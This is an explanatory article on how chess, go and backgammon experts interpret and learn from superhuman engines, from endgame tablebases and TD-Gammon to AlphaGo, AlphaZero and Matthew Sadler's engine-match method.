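# Expert Interpreters of Superhuman Models: How People Explain and Learn from Systems That Outperform Them

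## What is an expert interpreter of a superhuman model, and why is one needed?

An expert interpreter of a superhuman model is a person skilled in some field who studies the output of a computer system stronger than any human in that field and explains that output to other people. A model is superhuman if it performs a particular task better than the best humans, even if it is useless at everything else. The role is clearest in chess, where professionals have used such programs for years.

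On 30 November 2026, in the sixth game of the World Chess Championship in Geneva, the challenger Javokhir Sindarov gave up a rook for a knight on his 13th move. Players usually count a rook as worth five pawns and a knight as three, so the trade lost material, and it gave Sindarov no forced win. The defending champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, lost in 25 moves, according to ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026). Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, included the sacrifice among its suggested moves, according to Hindustan Times' *All about Sindarov's stunning rook sacrifice against Gukesh*.

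For a position like this one, Stockfish gives a best move and a number but no reasons, so people had to supply the reasons. According to the newspaper, the knight had been guarding two central squares and holding back Black's pawns, and its removal also opened a line for Black's bishop towards the white king. The grandmaster Peter Svidler said the move showed Sindarov's belief in active pieces. Magnus Carlsen, a five-time world champion, called it "abstract" and "difficult to understand", and suspected that Sindarov had prepared it at home. The newspaper also printed two exclamation marks after the move, chess shorthand for "brilliant", but these did not come from the engine either. Stockfish's developers say in their FAQ that it doesn't label moves as blunders or brilliancies, and that websites add those labels.

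Chess grandmasters interpret engines for the public daily. The free chess site Lichess publishes grandmasters' notes on the 2026 World Chess Championship match, and its report on the tenth game, *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026), faults Sindarov for drifting away from "engine-approved ideas". The engine's evaluations determine which ideas were good, and a grandmaster tells the reader what they were.

### What an engine computes

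An engine is a program that plays a board game and rates positions. One part, the evaluation, estimates how good a position is without looking ahead. The other part, the search, looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches.

In an invented example, White can choose between two moves. Black's possible replies to the first lead to positions that the evaluation rates at +3.0 and −2.0 for White. Replies to the second lead to positions rated +0.1 and +0.4. The search assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −2.0 and the second +0.1, and the engine ranks the second higher. It repeats the search one half-move deeper each time until time runs out, then plays the highest-ranked move.

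Searching every possible line soon becomes impossible, because a typical position allows 20 to 40 moves. Stockfish therefore drops most branches early and follows a few very far. Its developers report that version 15.1, at a depth of 50 half-moves, considers about 1.5 moves on average at each step. That makes 1.5^50, or about 640 million positions, compared with about 10^74 in a full tree with 30 moves at each step. As a result, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would have found at a lower depth. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, cites an estimate that a grandmaster considers about 100 positions per turn and a machine more than ten million.

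Stockfish's rating of a chess position looks like a count of pawns, and it used to be roughly that, but it now stands for a probability. A rating of +1.0 means Stockfish would win half its games from that position against an equally strong opponent, at about a minute per side. A rating of 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Neither rating describes what would happen between two tired people in the fourth hour of a game, when one of them may find a 0.0 position very hard to hold.

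### How large the gap is

Chess measures playing strength by Elo rating, a number from which one can compute the expected result between two players. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the stronger side leads by d rating points, the weaker side's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. Carlsen's peak rating of 2882 is the highest any human has reached, and Anicker compares it with an estimate of 3642 for Stockfish in April 2025. With a gap of 760 points, Carlsen's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(760/400)), or about 0.012. At his peak, he would expect to score about one point in 80 games, for example from two draws and 78 losses. Anicker likens the gap to the one between a decent amateur and the world champion. That is roughly right, but a player 760 points below Carlsen's peak would be rated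 2122, somewhat above the 1800 to 2000 that the study gives for a good amateur.

The figure is rough because a rating only measures strength relative to the opponents it was earned against, and Carlsen played people while Stockfish played other engines. Engine lists also disagree. Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3608 in the same month, which would give Carlsen one point every 66 games. Chessdom reported a rating of 3707 on the Top Chess Engine Championship list, which would give him one point about every 116 games. CCRL (2025) rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4080 in Fischer random chess, a variant that shuffles the starting position, so that rating should not be compared with Carlsen's.

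A direct measurement is also unlikely. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to place the program on the human rating scale, since a human would have to play it long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins. A player who scored one point in every 80 games, all from draws, would need about 200 games to collect five draws. Despite this uncertainty, no human can check the engine's judgement by playing better than it does.

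### Why the makers cannot simply say

The programmers of older engines could partly explain how their engine rated a position. Up to version 11, Stockfish's evaluation was a handwritten formula. It added up weighted features that the programmers thought relevant, such as the number of pawns, the safety of the king and the mobility of the pieces. Anyone could see how much king safety had contributed to a rating.

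Being able to read the old evaluation did not help people much. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, said in an interview for *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Derek Metcalf's 2022 essay in The Gradient, that much of what the evaluation registered at first glance was wrong, and that the search then corrected the errors. So people could read only the weak part of the engine, because its strength came from a search over millions of positions, too many for anyone to read through.

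Neural networks then removed the readable part as well. DeepMind built AlphaZero in 2017 and gave it the rules of chess but no human advice on judging positions. It learned by playing against itself (self-play), starting with random moves and adjusting its evaluation after wins and losses over an enormous number of games. Its makers wrote the procedure that adjusts the numbers in the network, but not the numbers themselves. They can print out every number, but none carries a label such as "king safety", and any idea the network uses may be spread across thousands of them. Yet the network clearly contains a lot of chess knowledge. Sadler guesses that Leela, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, would play at the level of a strong International Master (the title just below grandmaster) without looking ahead.

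Stockfish's developers ran into the same difficulty with their own program. After they adopted a small neural network for the evaluation, the score no longer had a fixed relation to the value of a pawn. According to a developers' note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a score of 1.13 pawns went with a 50% chance of winning in June 2020, but by July 2022 the same chance required a score of 1.67. Nobody had decided on this change. To work out what the score meant, the developers had the program play itself and fitted the results, then rescaled the score. They judge proposed improvements in much the same way, over tens of thousands of test games. Similarly, a pharmacologist can know from trials that a drug works well before anyone can explain how.

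### Three kinds of knowing

Knowing that an output is right, knowing why it is right, and knowing why the model produced it are easy to confuse.

In the rook sacrifice example, a spectator with Stockfish on a phone can learn that the move is good without any skill at chess, by trusting the program's record. Why the move is good depends on the position. For example, the knight may have been holding back Black's central pawns, which would be true or false even if nobody had ever built an engine. To explain why Stockfish rated the move highly, we would need to know which branches its search kept and what in its network raised the ratings of the positions at the end of those branches.

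A person can have any one of these without the others. Professional players memorise long engine sequences before a game, so they often know that a move is right but little more. Anicker quotes a commentator at the 2024 championship who called the disconnect between a player's computer preparation and the player's own understanding "terrible", and notes that players frequently go wrong soon after the opponent leaves the memorised path. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) notes that the players in the current match also have to understand why the moves in their files are supposed to be good. Sindarov's reasons for the sacrifice are not evidence of what happened inside Stockfish. Someone with a complete log of the search, covering 640 million positions, would know exactly how the engine arrived at its move but would be no better at chess.

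An explanation of a model can therefore succeed or fail in two separate ways, as an account of the model and as a source of useful ideas. A faithful explanation gives the reasons that actually produced the model's output. A rationalisation is a plausible reason supplied afterwards, which may not be the one that produced the output, but it can still be good chess. Sadler told Metcalf about an example from Peter Heine Nielsen, who was Carlsen's second (an assistant who prepares a player for opponents, now mostly with engines). Nielsen said the team had come up with a new idea by reasoning that since AlphaZero favoured one thing, it might also favour another. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero do anything of the sort. The connection was unfounded as an account of AlphaZero, but it still gave the team an idea to use.

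A rationalisation cannot be trusted to predict the model's behaviour. If the guarded squares drove Stockfish's rating, a similar position in which the knight guards nothing important should get a different rating. If something else drove it, a student who has learned the explanation will expect the wrong thing from the engine next time, and may not notice.

Everyday speech blurs the difference between an engine's output and a commentator's interpretation of it. Anicker searched 271 hours of commentary on top tournaments between 2013 and 2024 and found that commentators most often reported an evaluation with "the engine says" or "the computer says" (158 instances), although engines usually output no language. Anicker defends the habit, arguing that treating an engine as if it had plans and opinions is the most efficient way for a person to deal with it. That seems right for someone playing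 against an engine, but it creates a problem for someone listening to an explanation. A sentence that begins "the engine wants" may report the output or the commentator's own theory, and the listener can't tell which from the grammar.

Two other groups work on these systems, with different aims. The engineer who builds the model mostly needs to know that its outputs are good, and can test this without being much of a chess player. The researcher who studies its internals looks in the network itself for why the model produced what it did, as DeepMind's researchers have done with AlphaZero. The interpreter usually works from the moves and numbers the system outputs, and tries to explain why they are right in terms another person can use. These groups sometimes work together. Chess masters helped write the old evaluation formulas, and DeepMind invited Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Woman International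 Master, to analyse AlphaZero's games.

### Metcalf's thesis

Metcalf wrote the essay in *The Gradient* as a doctoral candidate working on machine learning for drug discovery, and looked to chess for signs of what experts in other fields might do. The essay argues that expert interpreters emerged in games after superhuman models had reshaped those games, and that they may appear in other fields as strong models arrive.

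Its central image is tasseography, the art of telling fortunes from tea leaves. The user of an opaque model supplies an input, receives a pattern, and has to interpret it. The comparison is a little unfair to chess, because a strong engine's moves carry a great deal of information about the position, while tea leaves carry none about the future. But the reader faces the same problem in both cases, since a fluent but wrong reading sounds like a correct one and the pattern itself doesn't reveal the error.

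Metcalf's other main claim is that the quality of an explanation depends on the skill of the person asking. Practised users of a search engine get better results than novices because they know what to type, and Sadler thinks that asking the right questions matters just as much with a chess engine. Automatic tools have not removed the need for this skill. DecodeChess, a service that turns Stockfish's output into sentences, gave Sadler one very good insight mixed with "about fifty other insights that are not at all relevant", and it takes a strong player to pick out the good one. Tools that only flag blunders are enough for weak players, who make many of them, but do little for grandmasters, whose mistakes tend to be small and to have consequences much later. Sadler's own method is to have engines play many games from a position and look for what the good outcomes have in common.

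The essay rests on one game and mostly on one interview, so its forecast about other fields is a conjecture. Anicker's study gives a reason to doubt it. People value human chess for its own sake and will watch, and pay for, a human account of it. In radiology, the accuracy of the diagnosis matters most, and a field judged mainly by its results may find it hard to keep a central place for people once a machine gets better results alone. Metcalf's essay offers a partial reply. Chess engines are now so reliable that a second hardly needs to doubt them and can concentrate on turning their output into something a human can remember and play. Most other fields have no model that reliable, so an expert there has to make the output usable and also judge whether it is right in each case.

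## How did the role begin?

The first people to explain superhuman play were a few chess endgame specialists. By the early 1980s, well before a chess program could beat the world champion, computers had completely solved some endgames, the last stage of a game when few pieces are left. The solutions were never wrong, but they consisted only of moves and numbers, without reasons. The specialists tried to turn them into something a player could learn.

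### Perfect play, worked out backwards

An endgame tablebase is a complete table of perfect play for chess positions with few pieces left. To build one, a program lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and marks those where Black is in checkmate. It then works backwards from those positions, one half-move at a time.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on g7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is Black's turn. The black king can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen can give checkmate immediately in either case. The positions after Black's move are therefore one half-move from mate, and the position before it is two. Any position from which White could have reached that earlier position in one move is at most three half-moves from mate.

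If D is the number of half-moves to mate, the program fills in the table with two rules:

White to move: D = 1 + the smallest D that White can reach

Black to move: D = 1 + the largest D that Black can reach

The rule for Black applies only if every legal move leads to a position that already has a number, because otherwise Black can escape. The program stops when it can number no more positions, and White cannot force a win from any that are left. Many tables use the same method but count the moves to a decisive capture instead of to mate.

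Every move in a tablebase has a complete and faithful explanation, for example, that it mates in 40 moves while the alternative takes 41. Such explanations don't help a player who has to choose a move without the table.

### Roycroft and the two bishops

John Roycroft, a British endgame scholar, edited and published *EG*, a quarterly magazine about chess endings. At Roycroft's suggestion, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a database for king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess theorists had generally considered this ending a draw. The database showed that the bishops win from all but a few of about 250 million positions, and *EG* published the result in 1983.

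Donald Michie, an AI researcher at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, wanted to know whether a machine that already held all the answers could help experts master a subject too complicated for them to learn unaided. Roycroft became the test case. He had already passed an easier test by playing the ending of rook against knight without error. For the two bishops, he played against the database after preparing with very little access to it, and again after studying it as much as he liked. The database gave him every best move for any position and the length of the remaining win. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes the outcome as partial mastery.

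Roycroft also wrote down what he had learned, dividing a win of maximum length into five phases:

1. White frees a restrained king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Over about 14 moves, White drives Black out of the centre and into a fortress known since 1851, with the knight diagonally next to a corner and the king beside it.
3. White needs about eight moves to force the black king out in such a way that Black cannot rebuild the fortress in any corner.
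4. For more than 20 moves Black tries to rebuild it anyway, and fails.
5. In the last dozen moves or so, White wins the knight.

These phases give a student intermediate goals. But Roycroft could say little more about the fourth and longest phase than that it was "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and that no textbook covered it. A student would know where the phase starts and ends but not what to do in between.

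A harder ending, queen against two bishops, produced even less. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters and endgame analysts a single 71-move win, with best play by both sides, and asked them to describe what was happening. Only three replied, all anonymously. One found no special phases. Another compared the win to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen, and divided it into stages of 10, 33 and 28 moves. The third, who wrote the longest reply, put the boundaries at moves 5, 24 and 60. The first found the white king "not very active", while the third described a whole phase of bringing it to the centre.

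The experts looked at the same perfect moves but did not see the same structure in them, though three answers about one line of play cannot show that no explanation exists. The respondent who wrote the longest reply said that people "invent" phases when they translate for humans, and asked, "but are they really there?" This respondent noticed only known manoeuvres, but the computer might have played new ones that the respondent missed. The respondent gave no rule for finding the manoeuvres in the right order and suspected that none existed. In this respondent's view, the most important lesson was that the queen wins unless Black reaches one particular fortress, which gave players who would once have agreed to a draw a reason to play on.

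Michie hoped that software would eventually do the explaining. One of the project's programs, CIGOL, looked for regularities in examples, invented a concept when doing so would shorten its rules, and prompted the user to name it. In a demonstration, it received two positions that were illegal because the kings stood next to each other. It produced a relation labelled "p39", which the user named "adjacent". The demonstration involved only three pieces and a concept that every beginner knows, so it was far simpler than explaining a 71-move win.

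Roycroft's ending did prove useful in at least one important game. At the Linares tournament in 1992, the grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman, both among the 13 people Roycroft had written to, adjourned a game that could lead to two bishops against knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared from published computer analysis of the ending and won when they resumed. The same article notes that databases had had little other effect on grandmaster play.

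### Nunn's rules, and the wins without any

John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, published three books based on tablebases between 1992 and 1995, covering rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights. Nunn (1993) listed uses for databases, such as correcting existing theory, checking old games, and reducing simple endings to something a person might memorise. They could also help people find general rules of "wide though not universal application".

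In a 2002 review of Nunn's book *Secrets of Pawnless Endings*, published under the same title, Haworth describes Nunn's method as combining perfect information, a careful choice of positions, and readable commentary where the point of a move could be found. Nunn added an exclamation mark by hand after a move if it was the only way to win, ignoring alternatives that merely wasted time. Anyone with the table can check these marks, unlike the two the newspaper gave Sindarov's sacrifice.

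ChessBase's *Nunn on Understanding Chess Endgames* credits Nunn with explaining many mysteries in human terms, but recalls that some people feared "soulless machines" would kill the game. Human players did have room to improve. Haworth notes that they reached the theoretically correct result in only two-thirds of the games in Nunn's book on pawnless endings, although Nunn picked those games and they may not be typical.

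The method became harder to apply as the tables grew. The longest win with five pieces takes 115 moves. With six it takes 262, with seven 549, and the longest known win with eight pieces and no pawns takes 584, according to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases* (2022). Most moves in such a win look as arbitrary to a grandmaster as to a beginner. Haworth compared the six-piece endings to a "combinatorial maze", although he thought some understandable themes remained. He ended his review with a puzzle taken from a longest win, which White completes on move 122, and implied that a human was unlikely to come close to solving it.

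Counter-intuitive ideas also appear in endings that occur in real games, not only in exotic ones that never do. Nunn (2013) used seven-piece tables to recheck a classic book on rook endings by Grigory Levenfish and Vasily Smyslov. He found that such ideas were relatively common in rook and two pawns against rook and pawn, an ending that often arises in practice. Good rules can therefore coexist with many exceptions that experts have missed for decades.

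### A backgammon opening changes

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After training on 1.5 million games, one version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. It was about as strong as the best humans but not clearly superhuman, so an expert could still sensibly overrule it. Robertie wrote a book about playing against it. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its judgement of unclear positions was better than his own and claimed to be better only in small technical matters.

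TD-Gammon's best-known influence was on the opening. In backgammon, two players race 15 checkers each around a board of 24 points, moving according to two dice. If a checker is alone on a point, an opponent who lands there sends it back to the start.

With an opening roll of 4-1, backgammon experts used to move one checker from point 13 to point 9 and another from point 6 to point 5. The lone checker on point 5 was a gamble. If it survived, the player could add a second checker next turn and hold one of the most valuable points on the board. But two opposing checkers were four points behind it, and 15 of the 36 possible rolls (42%) would let one of them hit it: 11 rolls contain a 4, two are a 3-1, and the other two are double 1 and double 2. A hit set the player back 20 steps, out of the 167 needed to finish.

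TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of its rearmost checkers from point 24 to point 23. This does less to build a strong point, but a checker hit there loses only one or two steps. Analysts compare such moves with rollouts, in which the program plays both sides from a position thousands of times and averages the results. In TD-Gammon's rollouts, the new move scored better by less than a twentieth of a point per game, where an ordinary win is worth one point. Most experts switched to it, even though a person would need thousands of games to notice such a small gap.

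This explanation is much more likely to be right than the sheepdog comparison. It is short, it gives the drawbacks of each move, and a player can apply the same reasoning to other rolls. TD-Gammon played the moves in the rollouts, so they were not independent evidence, but later, stronger programs also rate the new move higher with 4-1. With 2-1 they rate the corresponding old and new moves about equally, so a blanket rule against the gamble would have been too broad.

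### Fan Hui and move 37

Go players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In October 2015 Fan Hui, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* notes that Fan was not among the world's top 300 players. Lee Sedol, who was among the top three, studied those five games and predicted he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He lost 4–1 in March 2016 to a version that had improved by playing more games against itself.

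Fan had meanwhile begun working with DeepMind as an adviser. He later wrote commentaries on AlphaGo's games for other players, drawing on the views of two of China's strongest professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. He was qualified for the job because he had played AlphaGo and then spent months watching it closely, even though stronger players were available.

The most famous move he had to explain was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game against Lee. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge, to press Lee's stone down. Players often do this on the fourth line, but on the fifth it normally looks too generous, because the opponent gets solid territory along the fourth.

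On the English broadcast, the professional player Michael Redmond could not tell whether the move was good or bad, and his co-host thought it was a mistake. Fan was also puzzled at first, but within minutes he saw how the stone worked with Black's other stones and called the move beautiful. By the time AlphaGo won the game, many commentators considered the move a stroke of genius. Lee later said it had convinced him that AlphaGo was creative.

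AlphaGo gave no reasons in the meantime. Some of the change came from closer study of the board, as in Fan's case, but some probably came from the result. DeepMind also reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. The estimate came from a network trained on 30 million positions from human games. It measures only how unusual the move was, though it is often quoted as evidence of how good the move was.

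AlphaGo's design helps explain its play. According to Scientific American, it would choose a 90% chance of winning by two points over an 85% chance of winning by 50. A commentator who assumes that AlphaGo plays every move to gain territory will therefore mistake some good moves for errors. A commentator could also mistake errors for good moves. In the fourth game, three days after move 37, AlphaGo again made a series of bizarre moves, but these were errors, and Lee won.

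### Sadler, Regan and AlphaZero

DeepMind brought in outside interpreters again for AlphaZero. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. Sadler and Regan then studied its games and published *Game Changer* in 2019. According to Metcalf's essay in The Gradient, the book sorts AlphaZero's play into recurring patterns that Sadler and Regan think set it apart from earlier engines. Not everyone accepts that these patterns were new.

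Roycroft had tried to explain how to win one ending, and Fan wrote about individual games. Sadler and Regan tried to describe a whole style of play to ordinary chess players. Sadler has since reported regularly on the Top Chess Engine Championship, a contest between programs. Metcalf likens these reports to a sports column.

### Perfect tables and fallible networks

The early interpreters were strong players who wrote for other players, and most had unusual access to the system they explained. Roycroft had suggested the database he studied, and Robertie played TD-Gammon at length. Access mattered most with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released to the public. Readers could replay the published games, but they could not enter their own positions to test an explanation, as anyone with a tablebase can.

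A tablebase also settles whether a move is right. If someone proposes a rule for an ending, a program can test it on every position and count the exceptions. An interpreter of AlphaGo had no such check, so they had to judge whether a strange move was brilliant, as in the second game, or a blunder, as in the fourth.

Yet tablebases, which play perfectly, were often harder to learn from than neural networks. A tablebase looks up each position separately, so its moves may not follow any pattern simple enough for a person to remember. A network has to judge positions it has never seen, so it must rely on regularities, some of which a person may be able to learn. The backgammon opening and the 71-move win that three experts described in three different ways both fit this explanation. They suggest that a machine's strength is a poor guide to how much its interpreters will be able to teach, though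 the comparison is not entirely fair, since an opening move is easier to explain than a long endgame and people tend to remember the successes.

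## How does a grandmaster get a lesson out of an engine?

Matthew Sadler gets most of his lessons by having engines play out the same position many times and then reading the games. He told The Gradient in 2022 that from a mass of such games he can deduce, for example, that a player has to exchange queens in one position and rooks in another. Sadler (2021), in *The Silicon Road to Chess Improvement*, gives the whole routine:

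1. He analyses a game for a couple of hours without an engine, in blocks of 15 minutes, and writes up his thoughts after every two or three blocks.
2. He checks his notes with an engine and picks 10 to 15 positions to investigate. He prefers those where a human would want to play a move that the engine ignored.
3. He has two engines play a match from these positions, with two or three games per position for each choice of colours.
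4. He plays through all the games, between 40 and 120 of them, and picks out the important ones. They usually raise new questions, so he runs more games until he has answered them.
5. He reduces the results to words, with as few sequences of moves as possible. He keeps the most spectacular games because they help him remember.
6. If he still doubts the engines' play, he plays a few games from the position himself.

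Some of what Sadler writes in the first step will conflict with the engine's analysis, but without that step he would not know which of the engine's moves he had failed to understand. When the engine does not choose a move that looks natural to him, his judgement differs from the engine's, and the games show him what happens if someone plays that move.

Sadler writes that nobody can copy an engine's calculations, but people can put the resulting plans into words and reuse them by analogy. The description often needs to include when the plan applies. In blog posts from September 2025, Sadler analysed a human game in which Black could have exchanged pieces on a central square at several points between moves 16 and 20. The exchange could weaken White's attack, but "exchange in the centre" was too crude a rule, and Sadler went on to ask when it was a good idea.

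### One pawn and 78 games

Players call the pawn at each edge of the board the rook's pawn because it starts in front of a rook. A castled king usually sits near a corner behind three pawns, the outermost being a rook's pawn. *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) devotes a chapter to attacks in which AlphaZero advanced its own rook's pawn towards the enemy king. In *The Silicon Road*, Sadler found the same advance useful in defence, and for one game he reports how often it mattered who had done what.

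In the game, from 2020, Stockfish played White against a weaker engine called Ethereal. Both kings had castled on the right side of the board, as seen from White's side. White was slightly better, and all the play was on the left. Sadler saw little chance for Black to start anything on the right.

Sadler then had two versions of Stockfish play on from various points in the game. The older one used a handwritten evaluation, and the newer one added a small neural network. The newer version had already impressed him in other matches. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, he writes that he was most surprised that it defended even better than the old one.

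Playing Black, the newer version kept defending in the same way. It set up a solid position on the left, with a bishop guarding its pawn there, and pushed its rook's pawn on the right towards the white king. According to Sadler, Black could take space on the right because White had sent many of its pieces to the left, and White then couldn't play freely on either side. The advance also loosened the pawns around Black's own king. Ideally, White would have exploited this by pushing a pawn to open lines there, but the older Stockfish never managed to.

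Ethereal did not move its rook's pawn. On move 31 White placed a bishop close to the black king, leaving it with almost nowhere to go and in danger from any check along the back row. If the rook's pawn had moved, the king could have stepped up into the space behind it.

| Starting point of the engine games | White wins | Draws | Black wins | White's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to White's 27th move | 0 | 43 | 1 | 49% |
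| After White's 31st move | 28 | 6 | 0 | 91% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain a jump of 42 percentage points. The counts show that Black's position went from safe to nearly lost within four moves, but not that the rook's pawn made the difference, because both sides also moved other pieces in the meantime. The most direct evidence for the pawn's role is a game starting at move 29, in which Black pushed it immediately and drew after 246 moves. Sadler prints three more draws in which Black pushed the pawn, but they started from earlier positions, where nearly every game was drawn. The explanation about the king's escape square makes sense, and a larger batch of games from move 29, with and without the pawn move, could test it.

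### How much a hundred games can show

Most differences are much smaller than this one. In an invented example, an interpreter suspects that White should exchange queens in some position. White scores 62% in 100 engine games that start after the exchange, and 48% in 100 games that start after a move that avoids it. The difference is 14 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error in such a difference, is

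√(v₁/100 + v₂/100)

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of a single game's result in the two batches. Without any draws, they are 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236 and 0.48 × 0.52 = 0.250, so the standard error is 7.0 points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 0 to 28 points. Draws make the results less scattered. If 60 games in each batch were draws, the standard error would be 4.3 points and the range about 6 to 22.

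So exchanging queens probably helps in this position, but it might help a little or a lot. Even this conclusion assumes that the games are independent, but engines that start from the same position often repeat the same moves. If each batch contained only 25 different games, the error would double, and with 60% draws the range would run from −3 to 31.

How the interpreter sorts the games also matters. If the engines had started from one position and chosen whether to exchange queens, White might have exchanged mostly in games that were already going well, which would make the exchange look better than it was. An interpreter who compares the games on 20 features that have no effect on the result should expect about one of them to pass a test at the 95% confidence level by chance.

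Even a real advantage of 14 points wouldn't show why the exchange works, whether it works in similar positions, or whether a person could use it. A human might prefer to keep the queens on if the opponent is likely to make mistakes in that position.

Sadler's matches include only about four to six games per position, far too few to detect a difference of 14 points. The score can only reveal large effects like the one at move 31, so for the rest he reads the games and looks for plans that recur. He therefore relies largely on his chess skill where a larger experiment would use statistics, and a reader without that skill can't easily check the result.

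### Why he looks in the evaluation

Sometimes a grandmaster gets an explanation from the games but hardly any lesson. *Explaining complex tactics* (Sadler, 2025) starts from a game that Stockfish drew against the engine Torch. The game ended after 24 moves with Black seemingly in serious trouble, and Sadler could not see why it was a draw. He ran many engine games from move 25 on. He also gave White an extra move to find out what White was threatening.

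Black's most natural defence, a pawn move in the centre, was a blunder. The right move was to put a rook on a file where a bishop blocked it, which looked weak and slow. But if White carried out its threat, Black could sacrifice the rook six moves later and checkmate. Anyone with an engine can check this explanation, but it depends on the exact placement of the pieces, so it teaches a student about only one position.

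Sadler prefers to look for lessons in an engine's evaluation of positions rather than in its search, which he told The Gradient goes "way too deep" to explain. People can look only a few moves ahead, and strong players rely heavily on recognising the kind of position in front of them. They can learn from an engine to judge positions better, but they can't search through millions of positions as it does.

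His own method depends on search, since the engines in his matches look ahead at every move. He takes from their games a judgement that already includes the results of that search. AlphaZero trained in a similar way. David Silver, its lead researcher, explains in *Game Changer* that the network learned to suggest immediately the moves that AlphaZero had chosen after a long search.

The Leela engine lets a person see such first impressions directly. Leela normally examines millions of positions, called nodes, per move. If the user sets the limit to one node, the network evaluates only the position on the board and gives each legal move a probability, and Leela plays the move with the highest probability. Lichess describes this as playing on pure intuition.

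Sadler played 101 games against Leela on one node for *The Silicon Road*. He won 73, drew 11 and lost 17, and was shocked to lose so many. Leela often got a better position from the opening and attacked surprisingly well, but it missed small tactics and defended badly. Sadler guessed that it played like a strong International Master, a title that requires a rating of 2400, and the results roughly support him. By the rating formula, his score of 78½ points corresponds to a lead of about 217 rating points. Lichess put his own rating close to 2700, which would place Leela a little below 2500. This estimate is rough because Sadler spent only 5 to 15 minutes on each game and may have played below his usual strength.

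AlphaZero's first choice of move can also be badly wrong. In one position from *Game Changer*, it would have retreated a bishop after searching one node. Its network gave that move a probability of 30%, and a central pawn advance 10%. After a search of only 64 nodes, the pawn advance had the highest expected score of the 19 moves listed, at 87%. The retreat's expected score was 60%, and 16 of the other moves were rated at least as high.

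### Three evaluations, and what each can teach

Stockfish's old handwritten evaluation showed how much each feature of a position contributed to its score. In a sample position that Sadler and Regan print, White is 52 units behind on material and 28 on pawn structure but 79 ahead on king safety, and with some smaller items the total is −8, almost level. The formula has a second set of weights for the endgame, where king safety counts for only 18 and the material deficit for 306, and the total falls to −283. A player could read this as advice to attack and avoid exchanges. But the advice is reliable only if the weights are, and Sadler thinks the old evaluation was often wrong at first glance.

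The small network in later versions of Stockfish evaluates positions better, but nobody can read the reasons for its evaluations off a table. Its designers built it for speed. A move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only what those squares affect. This leaves time to search many more positions, and the search corrects the network's mistakes. Sadler notes that Stockfish uses the network only in quiet positions, where no tactics are under way.

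Leela's network is much larger and slower than Stockfish's, and its evaluations have to be good because Leela searches fewer positions. Stockfish is the stronger engine overall, but a player can learn more from Leela's evaluation of a position before any search. Sadler still has to work out the reasons for that evaluation himself, since Leela's network is no easier to interpret than Stockfish's.

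### Was any of it new?

Besides the rook's-pawn march, *Game Changer* describes how AlphaZero restricted the opponent's pieces, sacrificed material for long-term advantages, and exchanged the opponent's active pieces to leave only passive ones. Sadler and Regan could test some of their ideas. *When Magnus met AlphaZero* (Nielsen, 2019) reports that they put hypotheses to DeepMind's team and asked for experiments.

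They also counted features of the games and found, for instance, that AlphaZero's king tended to have more squares available to it than the kings of traditional engines. Over whole games, this could simply be because AlphaZero won more often than it lost, and a checkmated king has no squares left. But Nielsen points out that the difference already appeared in the opening, where AlphaZero's wins cannot explain it as easily.

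The grandmaster Andrew Soltis concluded in a column for *Chess Life* that AlphaZero was getting credit for inventing "what every experienced player already knows." The column, which Chess for All Ages' *Interpreting AlphaZero* (2019) quotes at length, goes through the book's 14 features of AlphaZero's style. They include targeting the opponent's king, keeping its own king out of danger, trying to control the centre, and trading pieces when it is winning.

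*Game Changer* itself supplies some evidence for this. Sadler and Regan write that much of AlphaZero's play matches 200 years of human wisdom, and they include a game that Magnus Carlsen won against Vasily Ivanchuk in 2007, ten years before AlphaZero. On move 15, Carlsen pushed his rook's pawn towards Ivanchuk's castled king. Ivanchuk could not safely capture it because his queen would have been attacked with no good retreat. Carlsen pushed the pawn again, then moved a bishop and his queen near the king, threatening to exchange Ivanchuk's defending bishop and advance the pawn once more. Ivanchuk stopped this by moving a pawn in front of his king. Carlsen then returned his queen to his first row to attack along an open file on the other side of the board, and he won a piece.

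The best reply to Soltis comes from Matthew Lai, an engineer on the AlphaZero team. Lai told Sadler and Regan that concepts such as mobility had long been familiar in computer chess. But a handwritten formula applied them almost everywhere, so programmers had to give them low weights to keep them from doing harm in positions where they didn't fit. A neural network can learn to apply a concept only where it fits, so it can give it much more weight there. On this view, AlphaZero's contribution was to weight familiar ideas according to the position.

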